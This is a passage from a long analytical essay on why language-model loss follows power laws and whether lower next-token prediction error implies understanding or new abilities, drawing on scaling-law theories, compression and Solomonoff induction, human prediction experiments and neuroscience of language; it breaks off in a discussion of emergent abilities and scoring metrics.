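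An older explanation, the data-manifold account, is geometric. A larger network can divide the range of possible inputs into smaller regions and fit a simple function to each. If the inputs vary in d independent ways that matter for the prediction, halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many regions and parameters. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue that the loss then falls by a factor of 2^4, which makes the exponent 4/d. The rule worked well when they trained small networks to imitate others with a known number of inputs. For language, OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside GPT-type models. Their theory allows for this because simple structure in the data can make the exponent larger than 4/d, but this means the theory gives only a minimum for the exponent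 and doesn't predict its value.

The implied number of dimensions also depends heavily on how researchers train their models. Using a similar rule, in which the exponent is 2/d, *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gets about 26 dimensions from OpenAI's exponent and about 6 from DeepMind's. It attributes the difference to OpenAI having trained its large models on too little text.

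### Predicting the slope from the text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) were the first to calculate a language model's exponent from the text it learns from. They used two properties of the text to calculate the exponent that relates loss to the amount of training text.

The first, γ, describes how fast the next token becomes easier to predict as the context grows. If H_n is the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the previous n tokens, and H_∞ is the loss that remains with unlimited context, then H_n − H_∞ shrinks as n^(−γ). The second, β, describes how fast the statistical link between two tokens fades with distance. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, Cagnetta and colleagues compare how often one appears n places after the other with how often this would happen by chance. The strongest correlation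 in the resulting table falls as n^(−β).

The derivation has three steps. In a text of P tokens, coincidences produce false correlations of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect a real correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than P^(−1/2), which means that it can use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss is close to that of a perfect predictor with the same amount of context, so

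L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues applied this to TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On the WikiText figures, training on a hundred times as much text lets a model use context about 12 times as far back and cuts the excess loss by 48%.

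Cagnetta and colleagues tested the predictions by training models from scratch on different amounts of text from WikiText and TinyStories, using designs based on GPT-2 and LLaMA. The measured slopes agreed with the predictions over the whole range tested on WikiText and most of the range on TinyStories. In a more demanding test, they plotted a separate loss curve for each context length. The curves lay far apart, but when the researchers rescaled the axes using γ and β, the curves fell almost exactly on top of one another, as the theory predicted.

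The theory has no adjustable constants, but its predictions rely on measurements of trained models as well as text. Nobody can count how often every possible passage of twenty tokens occurs, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. In effect, they used a model's loss at different context lengths to predict the loss for different amounts of text. Several network designs gave similar values of γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text. The tests covered only a few tens of tokens of usable context. Current models take in more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions, and correlations may fade differently at such distances. Even within WikiText, β changes after about 32 tokens.

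### From word counts to the loss curve

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, starts from a simpler fact about text and states what each step of the argument requires. Zipf's law holds that the k-th most common word has a frequency of about k^(−z), with z close to 1. (The proof needs z to be slightly larger than 1.)

Heaps' law holds that a text of t words contains about t^q different words, where q = 1/z. If q is 0.8, a text ten times as long has about six times as many different words. Dębowski derives an upper limit on this growth from Zipf's law by assuming that each word is drawn independently. A lower limit follows as long as the text's statistics stay the same throughout and using a word doesn't make it too much more likely to recur. Real writers do repeat words in bursts, and the theorem allows for this, but the limit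 is then looser.

Hilberg's hypothesis holds that the total unpredictability of a text of t tokens is r × t plus a term that grows as t^q. The constant r is the unpredictability per token that never goes away, and the second term is what a reader could learn. Dębowski derives the hypothesis from Heaps' law by assuming that each token amounts to a reference and a fact, as if the writer picked an entry in an encyclopaedia and copied out what it said. The facts must not depend on the order in which the writer mentions them, and each must contain something that nobody could work out from the others.

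The last step, from Hilberg's hypothesis to the loss curve, requires assuming that a model's size limits how much information it can hold, and that the computation used in training limits how much information the model can contain beyond what follows directly from the text. Dębowski considers the second assumption more fragile. Together, the hypothesis and these assumptions limit how fast the loss can fall, with an exponent of at most 1 − q for data and (1 − q)/q for model size.

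Estimates from text compression put q at about 0.8, so the exponents should be no more than 0.2 and 0.25. OpenAI's 2020 measurements, 0.095 and 0.076, are well below those limits, but DeepMind's, 0.28 and 0.34, are above them. Either q was no more than 0.72 for DeepMind's text, or one of the assumptions fails. Dębowski notes that the compression estimates come from much smaller collections of text than developers train on.

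In the quantization model, which Dębowski treats as a special case, the exponent for data must be smaller than the one for model size. DeepMind's results satisfy this condition, but OpenAI's don't.

In the simplest version of Dębowski's model, the "facts" are random bits, some of which come up far more often than others, and a learner that only memorises them still produces a power law. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive a power law for a program that predicts each word only from the word before it, and their formula closely matches experiments on real text. Nobody would say that either learner thinks. The loss curve would therefore look the same whether the items that Michaud and colleagues call skills were methods of reasoning or trivia, so a smooth power law is not evidence for or against the view that a model understands what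 it reads.

### An explanation in which the text matters less

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come mostly from how networks work. In its last step, called softmax, a language model turns raw scores into probabilities. To move the probability of the right token from 0.9 towards 1, it has to keep widening the gap between the scores, while the correction it gets from each example keeps shrinking. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) shows that this alone makes the loss fall as the cube root of training time, even if nothing in the data follows a power law. Liu and Gore add terms for the network's width m and its number of layers ℓ:

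L = L₀ + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

Here τ is training time, adjusted for the size of the step at each update. If developers divide computation optimally between model size and training, the excess loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of computation, so halving the excess loss takes 64 times as much computation. The formula fits three families of models, including DeepMind's. Its exponent for data, 1/3, lies between DeepMind's reported 0.28 and the 0.37 from a later refit.

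Liu and Gore accept that Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents match early training, when a model's predictions are still vague. They say the curve later steepens towards an exponent of 1/3, and that the text then mainly affects the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃. They call this a hypothesis that needs more testing. The fits for width and depth are less conclusive than the one for training time.

The two accounts have different implications for a shortage of new text. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right about large models, models need more text to detect links over longer distances, so a shortage would slow progress. On Liu and Gore's account, the limit is the number of training steps, so training repeatedly on the same text might keep lowering the loss if that text is varied and good enough. Loss curves from training runs with plenty of fresh text don't show which account is right, because the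 amount of text and the number of steps rise together.

### Coveney and Succi's wall

Sceptics also argue from the small exponents. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) compares language models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging random samples. The error falls as the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times the computation, which scientists already consider a lot. With an exponent of 0.1, which Coveney and Succi consider generous for language models, the same reduction takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. With OpenAI's 2020 exponent for computation, about 0.05, it takes 10^20 times. Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling can't realistically make these models reliable enough for science.

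The arithmetic is right, but it treats the loss as an error rate. DeepMind's formula has a floor below which the loss can't fall, so no amount of computation could reduce Chinchilla's loss tenfold. A tenfold reduction is also unnecessary, because a model can answer a question correctly without matching a writer's exact words. Reducing only the excess above the floor tenfold takes about three million times the computation with DeepMind's exponents and a million times with Liu and Gore's. Those increases are still so large that Coveney and Succi have a good case that nobody will remove most of the remaining excess just by running the same method on more chips.

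They acknowledge that loss and error differ, since a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. But they expect the difference to disappear when models do quantitative science and mathematics, so those subjects are a fair test of the argument.

Exam results already contradicted this claim when it was written. On the MMLU exam, GPT-3 got 56% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 14% wrong, about a quarter as many. With an exponent of 0.05, that improvement should have taken about two trillion times GPT-3's computation, or 6 × 10^35 operations, far more than any company could perform. The mismatch is larger in mathematics. OpenAI's loss fell by only 23% between GPT-3.5 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems. Some gains, like those from GPT-4o to o3, came with almost no change in loss. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly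 identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

One reason is that a system can check its work. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten all fail is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. Ten times the computation therefore cuts failures from 70% to 2.8%, a factor of 25, without changing the loss. Coveney and Succi suggested a similar system, in which a language model proposes steps and other components evaluate them, but they thought it highly unlikely that systems of agents built on language models would scale sustainably. Their pessimism now looks mistaken for mathematics and programming, though it is more plausible for work that is hard to check.

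The calculation also assumes that the training method stays the same. In Liu and Gore's formula, a better method can lower the coefficients even if the exponents stay the same, and they mention a new training algorithm, Muon, that seems to do this. Such improvements are more valuable when the exponents are small. With an exponent of 0.05, a method that lowers the loss by 10% helps as much as using about eight times the computation.

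### Where the curve should bend, and what it leaves out

These theories use facts about text and networks to explain why the loss falls smoothly and, with less success, how steeply. They also give conditions under which the line should bend. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, it bends when the loss gets close to the unpredictability of the data, or when a model can improve further only by using dimensions it has so far ignored. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, it bends when a model has enough data to use the full length of context it can take in. In the quantization model, it bends if there are no more skills to learn or if the skills' frequencies stop following a power law.

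Nobody can yet turn these conditions into a date or an amount of computation. Pachocki writes that OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its test data. If the floor were 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would be 59% of the possible improvement, but if it were 0.3, the fall would be only 33%. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, still lists what causes power-law scaling and when it fails as open questions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the power law may partly be an artefact of how researchers fit their curves.

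A forecaster who extends the loss curve therefore has better grounds than one who extends an unexplained trend, provided that the text, the type of network and the training method stay roughly the same. This is the kind of local knowledge that Norton thought an induction needs. It supports a forecast for the next tenfold increase in computation much better than a forecast for a millionfold increase.

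None of the theories forecasts a particular ability. The quantization model comes closest, and Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. With α at 0.083, a skill half as common as one that models have just learned should need a model about 1.9 times as large. But nobody knows how often the ability to prove a new theorem would help to predict a page of the internet, or how many smaller skills it depends on. Reinforcement learning makes such an estimate even less useful, because developers can reward a skill that rarely appears in the text.

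## The claim that predicting text well requires understanding

Even the loss of Dębowski's simplest learner, which only memorises random bits, falls along a smooth power law, so a falling loss is not in itself a sign of thought. The prediction thesis adds the claim that a language model must learn how the process that produced the text works for its loss to get very low.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known version of this claim in a March 2023 interview with Patel. Patel had suggested that a system trained to predict what people write might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever replied that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind that token. The statistics of text come from people with thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he thought a network could deduce all of these from next-token prediction. He thought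 it could then work out how someone wiser and more capable than any real person would behave, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Text carries traces of the causes, the reasoning and the people that produced it.
2. Surface patterns, such as spelling and common phrases, are soon used up, so further gains in prediction need a model of those causes.
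3. Training at a scale that developers can reach finds such models instead of memorising.
4. Having such models amounts to understanding.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from information theory, in which predicting a text and compressing it are the same problem.

### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits (binary digits) as possible, and the receiver has the same predictive model as the sender. The best code spends about −log₂ p bits on a word to which the model gives probability p, so likely words get short codes. Say the text so far is "The kettle is" and the model allows four continuations:

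| Next word | Probability | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| empty | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| black | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| singing | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

No code is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where one ends. If the probabilities are right, the codes average 1.75 bits per word, compared with 2 bits for choosing among four words without a model. But if the next word is "singing" half the time and "hot" only an eighth of the time, the same codes average 2.5 bits, so this confident but wrong model does worse than no model.

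The loss is therefore the length of the compressed text per token. Dividing a loss in nats by 0.693 converts it to bits.

The receiver needs the model too, so the model's size has to count toward the compressed size. Otherwise a "model" that stored the whole text would compress it to nothing. One solution is for both sides to start with the same untrained network and train it on each token as it arrives. The sender then has to supply only a short training program instead of the trained model, and the length of the message is the sum of the losses on each token. Memorizing earlier text shortens the message only if it helps predict later text.

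Sutskever used compression to address a puzzle in an August 2023 talk at Berkeley, which *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes. Developers train a network to predict text but want it to do something else, such as answer questions, and it isn't obvious why the first should help with the second. Let X be a large body of text and Y the answers to an exam. A good compressor C never needs more space for the two together than for each separately:

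C(X and Y) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

The saving comes from structure that the text X and the answers Y share. If the answers take 1,000 bits alone but add only 200 bits to the compressed text, the text contains 800 bits of information about the answers. If X is random noise, there is no saving, and no other method could have learned anything useful from it.

### The ideal predictor, and why nobody can run it

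The best possible compressor would replace a text with the shortest program that prints it. The length of that program is the text's Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. In the first million digits of pi, for example, all ten digits are about equally common, so a compressor that relies on their frequencies needs about 3.3 million bits. A program that calculates pi might need only a few thousand bits, because it uses the rule that produced the digits.

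In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor based on this idea. It uses every program that assigns probabilities to text, gives each a starting weight of 2^(−length), and averages their predictions. Suppose that a program k bits long describes the process that really produces the text, and that it gives a text x the probability μ(x). The weighted average, M(x), includes this program, so

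M(x) ≥ 2^(−k) × μ(x)

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives the cost in bits:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + k

Solomonoff's predictor needs at most k more bits in total to encode a text than someone who knew the true process from the start, however long the text is. If k were a billion bits and the text ten trillion tokens long, the difference would average at most 0.0001 bits per token.

This is the best theoretical support for the prediction thesis. An ideal predictor will eventually predict text about as well as the process that wrote it, if some program can describe that process. The weights also partly resolve Goodman's puzzle. "Doubles every seven months" takes a shorter program than "doubles every seven months until the end of 2026, then stays level", though how much shorter depends on the programming language.

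But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor or calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Some programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A search may keep turning up shorter programs, but there is no general way to tell when it has found the shortest. So nobody can calculate how far a real model is from the ideal. Limiting each program's running time makes the search possible in principle but still impractical, because there are about 10^90 programs of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

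Sutskever said that the ideal is uncomputable. He argued that a neural network is itself a small computer, so training it resembles a search over programs with limited memory and steps. The analogy is reasonable, but Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply to training because it depends on averaging over every program. Training follows a single path through the possible settings of one network and may never come near the right program.

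Rushing and Gomez-Lavin identify another gap in researchers' inference that the simplest summary of the data must be something like a simulation of the world. They call this inference the compression hypothesis. "Simplest" has a technical meaning here, and critics dispute whether simplicity in that sense guarantees good predictions on new data.

### Branwen's ladder

Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes what a network would have to learn at each stage of training. It includes figures in bits per character, which Branwen based on watching small networks train and offers only as illustrations.

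| Loss, bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; all 256 possible characters are equally likely |
| about 5 | How common each letter and the space are |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| just under 3 | Which words appear together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| about 2 | Enough word order for "Jefferson was President after Washington" |
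| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genres; a few sentences at a time sound human |
| about 0.7 | Branwen's estimate of human performance |

The improvements in loss get smaller as the learning gets harder. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that knows nothing about gender and pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss on the sentence. A model that always gets the pronoun right avoids this, but averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the improvement is only 0.014 bits per character. A reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once, even though it barely changes the loss. Branwen estimates that other errors, such as describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

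Branwen concludes that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable, because by then only causality, common sense and insight into other people are left to learn. Similarly, nearly everyone handles ordinary actions equally well, but one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison.

The same arithmetic is a reason for doubt. Learning letter frequencies saves 3 bits per character, over 200 times as much as getting Janelle's pronoun right. Training rewards a model for whatever lowers the loss, and the most interesting abilities lower it very little.

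Branwen's figure for people is also uncertain. In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next character in a text and estimated a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Branwen's figure is near the bottom of that range, and GPT-3 may already have reached it. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, and an English token averages about four characters, so the loss is roughly 0.6 bits per character. The comparison is rough because Shannon's volunteers and GPT-3 worked on different text. But using other tests, Branwen guessed that GPT-3 still had about twice a person's error and would need 2.2 million times its training computation to catch up.

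### People against small models

One of the human scores that Branwen had to rely on was a perplexity of 12. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a perplexity of 12 is like choosing among 12 equally likely words. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced this number to a study in which people rated how human some sentences sounded but didn't predict any words. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of weak models and extended it far beyond them.

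Shlegeris and colleagues instead had people predict text as the models do. In their first experiment, 60 people read random passages from the web and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text, and even a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, scored higher than every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

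A person's single best guess doesn't show how likely they think the other tokens are, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So in the second experiment, 54 people saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one that GPT-2 had generated, and rated how likely each was. If someone thinks the wrong tokens together are three times as likely as the right one, they give the right one a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated such ratios from a sample of candidates. By this measure, too, people predicted worse than the smallest version of GPT-2.

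The size of the gap is uncertain. People aren't used to working with tokens, and the gap in the first experiment shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. In the second experiment, people had to choose from 11 fixed probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and bad calibration lowered their scores heavily. But an earlier study of a podcast transcript also found that a language model predicted better than people. The combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, while GPT-2 was right 36% of the time.

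These small models were far worse than people at almost everything else, including writing coherent text. This is a serious problem for any version of the thesis in which matching people at prediction is the test of understanding. Joar Skalse, in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, concludes that human-level prediction is evidently not enough for human-level question answering. Gwern.net's later essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) lists the result among the unexplained anomalies of AI. It says that something is missing from the simple account of pretraining and suggests that people predict the more important tokens better.

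A defender of the claim can explain how both findings could be true. Suppose that 95 tokens in a passage of 100 depend on style, names and stock phrases, and that a model's loss on each is 0.3 bits lower than a person's. The other five depend on reasoning, and the person's loss on each of those is 2 bits lower. The model's total loss is then 18.5 bits lower, although it reasons worse. Shlegeris and colleagues similarly argue that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor needs the probabilities of all of them, and some of those require more general knowledge than a person can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also warns that models' greater knowledge may distort the comparison, and adds that a good predictor may still be poor at planning.

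This reply preserves the thesis but makes it harder to test. If human-level loss isn't the threshold for understanding, the threshold must be some lower loss that nobody has specified, so a defender can always say that a failing model hasn't reached it yet.

### What text leaves out

Text almost certainly carries traces of its causes. Writers rely on logic, on causality and on objects staying where people put them, even when they mention none of these. But the traces may not be complete. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever described pretraining data as the whole world "as projected by people onto text", and a projection loses information. For example, a ball and a cylinder lit from one end can cast the same round shadow. Shadows from other angles would distinguish them, so the variety of the text matters as well as the amount.

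Text may leave out some information entirely. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, point out that people rarely write down what everyone knows, because they write to tell each other something new. Defenders of the claim answer that what writers leave out still affects what they write. For example, a story about ice left in a warm room may mention a puddle without saying that ice melts, and a model that hasn't learned this will give the puddle too low a probability.

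Sutskever gave a harder case, a man he had read about who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Feelings apparently guide people's choices in ways that their words don't fully record. Sutskever thought a model might acquire something similar from text but said this was not obvious.

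Another worry is that a model trained to predict text learns to reproduce writers' mistakes. If 30% of writers get a sum wrong, the ideal predictor assigns a 30% probability to a wrong answer. It may have to compute the right answer to distinguish careful writers from careless ones, but its training doesn't reward it for favoring that answer because it is true. Skalse argues more broadly that a language model learns to write text that would be unsurprising on the internet, which is very different from doing original science.

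Still, a predictor could become more capable than the people who wrote the text it predicts. For example, a page might show a very large number followed by the two primes its author multiplied to get it. The author only had to multiply, but predicting the primes requires factoring the number, which is much harder. This supports Sutskever's answer to Patel in principle, though it doesn't show that training would produce such a skill.

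### Memorising and modelling

Arithmetic is a good test of whether surface patterns are enough to predict text well. There are about eight billion ways to add two five-digit numbers. Memorising the common sums may at first be easier for a model than learning to add, but a table of every sum would take up an enormous amount of space, while one short method covers them all. Branwen argues that once a model has seen enough examples, the simplest thing that predicts sums correctly "just is arithmetic".

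But the web also contains an endless supply of rare names, dates and phrases, so a model that has learned the common patterns always has rarer ones left to learn. This is the premise's weakest point. Branwen worried that a model might go on absorbing such facts "without ever ascending to the higher planes of cognition". A defender can reply that general methods improve prediction more. A method that saves 1 bit every ten thousand tokens saves 20,000 times as much overall as a fact that saves 5 bits once in a billion tokens. Training therefore strongly favors general methods, as long as it can find them.

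The main question is whether training can produce a model that predicts text well enough to require understanding. Branwen called the thesis "logically impeccable" but at first found it unconvincing, because so many methods are universal in theory and useless in practice. For example, AIXI, Hutter's optimal agent, would solve every problem if anyone could run it. Learning to predict text that well might have required more text than exists, models many orders of magnitude too large to build, or a different design altogether. It took an experimental result, GPT-3, to change Branwen's mind.

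Skalse makes the same point with a lookup table that stores every passage it has seen and the token that followed. Given enough text and memory, the table would predict as well as anything can, so it satisfies every premise about what happens in the limit. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token passages, so nearly every passage the table is given will be new. An argument that works equally well for the table can't be a reason to expect much from language models. Someone defending the argument has to show that language models can learn to predict well with a practical amount of text and computation.

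Language models do much better than the table. Mahowald and colleagues cite a study showing that sequences of up to four words in GPT-2's writing had often appeared in its training text, but most longer ones were new. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments on models' behaviour and inner workings, concludes that the models do more than memorise and repeat.

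There are many possibilities between a lookup table and real understanding, however. Skalse compares some models to a child who has learned that anything times 0 is 0, that anything times 1 stays the same, and that 11 times a single digit repeats the digit. The child can pass an easy test without understanding multiplication. GPT-3 could play passable chess but couldn't find its way through a small maze described in words, which suggested to Skalse that it had memorised many chess positions and had not learned to search.

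Recent models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which is strong evidence that language models can do more than recombine memorised passages. The proofs are weaker evidence that learning to predict text gave them this ability, because developers also trained these models extensively with reinforcement learning.

Sutskever's emphasis had changed by November 2025. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and described a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and people to one who does nearly as well after 100 and will probably have the better career. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He had not given up the idea that text reflects the world, but he no longer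 seemed to think that more of the same training was the best way for models to learn about the world from text.

### Language and thought in the brain

Other critics draw on studies of the human brain. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence that language and thinking depend on different brain areas. One network of areas, mostly on the left side, responds when people understand or produce spoken, written or signed sentences. It responds little when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or consider what someone else believes.

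Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke, can barely produce or understand a sentence but can still solve mathematical problems and reason about cause and effect. Conversely, many people with Williams syndrome have an intellectual disability but nearly typical language skills. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any kind of thought that researchers have tested.

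Mahowald and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge and a sense of what other people think. They found that models since GPT-2 had largely mastered formal competence in English but were inconsistent in functional competence. GPT-3, for example, could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones. They explained the gap by arguing that predicting words teaches formal competence but not necessarily functional competence, so a fluent model can easily look more intelligent than it is.

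The best reply is that people used more than their brain's language network to write the training text. Writing a proof or a detective story also depends on other brain areas. A model that had learned only what the language network does would write grammatical sentences but predict poorly wherever the next word depends on a calculation or a motive. If its loss keeps falling, it must be getting some of those words right. A language model can also develop separate parts for separate jobs, so it doesn't have to resemble the brain's language network. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models do develop such parts.

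Mahowald and colleagues accept much of this. They grant that a system trained only on language could, in principle, acquire much of functional competence, because people put so much of their knowledge into words. Fedorenko and colleagues strengthen one premise of the thesis by describing language as a powerful means of passing on knowledge. But they also note that an efficient speaker omits what the listener already knows, which again leaves a gap in the record.

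Researchers still disagree about whether human thought depends on language. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts and doesn't merely express them. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults don't show that language and thought develop separately in children. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that the separation is already present in young children, and that deaf children who grow up with little or no language can still learn mathematics, although some kinds of reasoning develop late.

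Even if Fedorenko and colleagues are right about people, machines may learn differently. According to *Language and Thought* (2025), language models prove that strong inference abilities can arise through language alone, but people probably acquire many basic concepts, such as object and cause, without language.

The models that Mahowald and colleagues tested are long out of date, and current ones reason much better. This improvement doesn't refute their narrower claim that predicting words isn't enough, because they had already observed developers turning to other kinds of training to improve functional competence. The neuroscience shows that fluency alone is poor evidence of thought, but it doesn't set a limit on what a predictor can learn from people who were thinking when they wrote.

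### What counts as understanding

Branwen asks how we could deny that a model understands everything if it could predict the next character of any text as well as a person could. Branwen argues that such a model could at least replace people in any job that consists of writing. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that mastering the form of language is different from grasping its meaning, which concerns things outside language. On their view, a model that perfectly predicted text about lemons might still not know what "lemon" means.

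The two sides could agree on everything a model will do and still disagree about whether to call it understanding. A forecaster can mostly ignore that disagreement. To predict whether a model will be able to diagnose a fault in an engine it has never encountered, a forecaster only needs to know whether the model represents how engines work well enough to handle new cases. In this weaker sense of understanding, the last premise is nearly true by definition, and the thesis depends on what text contains and what models learn from it in training.

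### What the thesis predicts and a curve does not

A forecaster who extends a loss curve can predict next year's average loss on similar text. Someone who holds the prediction thesis should also expect a model to keep predicting well when the causes behind the text change. In Amodei's story, for example, Chuck moves something behind Mary's back. If an added sentence has a friend tell her what he did, a model that tracks what Mary knows will predict that she looks in the new place, but one that has memorised the usual pattern will still predict the old one. Mahowald and colleagues report that performance fell below chance when researchers made changes like this to tests that some language models had reportedly mastered.

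The thesis also implies that as the loss gets low, more of the remaining gain should come from words that depend on reasoning over long stretches of text, and less from names and stock phrases. The average loss can fall at the same rate whichever kind of word improves, so two models with identical losses could differ greatly in ability. If the thesis is right, the model that predicts the reasoning-dependent words better should cope better with unfamiliar problems.

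If the prediction thesis is right, the choice of training text should matter too. Suppose developers trained one model on explanations and another on arbitrary facts, and both loss curves followed the same power law. The curves would give no reason to expect the models to differ, but the thesis implies that only the first should get better at problems its training text never mentions. If the loss kept falling while models got no better at stories like the altered one about Mary, the curve would be as reliable as before, but the thesis would probably be wrong.

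## Whether lower prediction error brings new abilities

Engineers use the loss curve to plan training, but everyone else follows it because they expect models to gain new abilities as the loss falls. The prediction thesis gives a reason to expect this, since a model that represents the causes of a text could use that knowledge for other tasks. But a forecaster can't use either the curve or the thesis to predict which abilities will appear, or at what loss.

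### A hypothesis without a test

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the debate about scaling mixes a testable claim with an untestable one. The weak scaling hypothesis is testable because it would be wrong if the loss flattened while developers kept adding computation, as many sceptics expected. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find it uninteresting by itself, because it would hardly matter whether loss kept falling if loss had no connection with ability.

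The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls. Its defenders usually add that these abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably. If a developer trains a larger model and the loss falls as predicted, but the model can't do anything new, a defender can answer that the ability will come with the next model, or that it is already there and nobody has tested for it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that no result can refute the hypothesis until its defenders specify which abilities will appear and when.

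They contrast this with the study of emergence in cognitive science, where researchers try to explain how networks of simple units could produce abilities that people are known to have. Because the researchers know which abilities they have to explain, their explanations can fail.

The problem is that a single example would prove the claim that some new ability will appear eventually, but no number of failures would refute it. A forecaster can make the claim refutable by adding a limit, for example by predicting that a model with a loss below 0.70 will be able to do a named task. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin allow for this, since they object to the hypothesis only in its current form. Evidence can also count against a claim without refuting it. If the loss fell by a fifth and models gained no new abilities, most people would become less confident that another drop of a fifth would help.

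Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also worry about what counts as an ability. Psychologists trust tests of whether great apes understand what others believe, partly because the results correlate and partly because apes evolved in groups where this understanding was useful. Language models have no such history. Journalists have reported IQs of 150 for GPT-4 and 100 for Claude 3, but the models' results lack the correlations that make an IQ test a measure of general intelligence in people. A forecaster can avoid most of this difficulty by predicting which tasks a model will do instead of which mental faculties it will have. We don't need a theory of machine intelligence to check whether a model has proved an open conjecture, though we can infer little about anything else from a forecast about proofs.

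### Abrupt abilities

The idea that models suddenly gain abilities became popular in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected dozens of examples. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, for instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the definition is too broad, because language would count as emergent in every child.

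In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If an answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
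| 97% | 86% |

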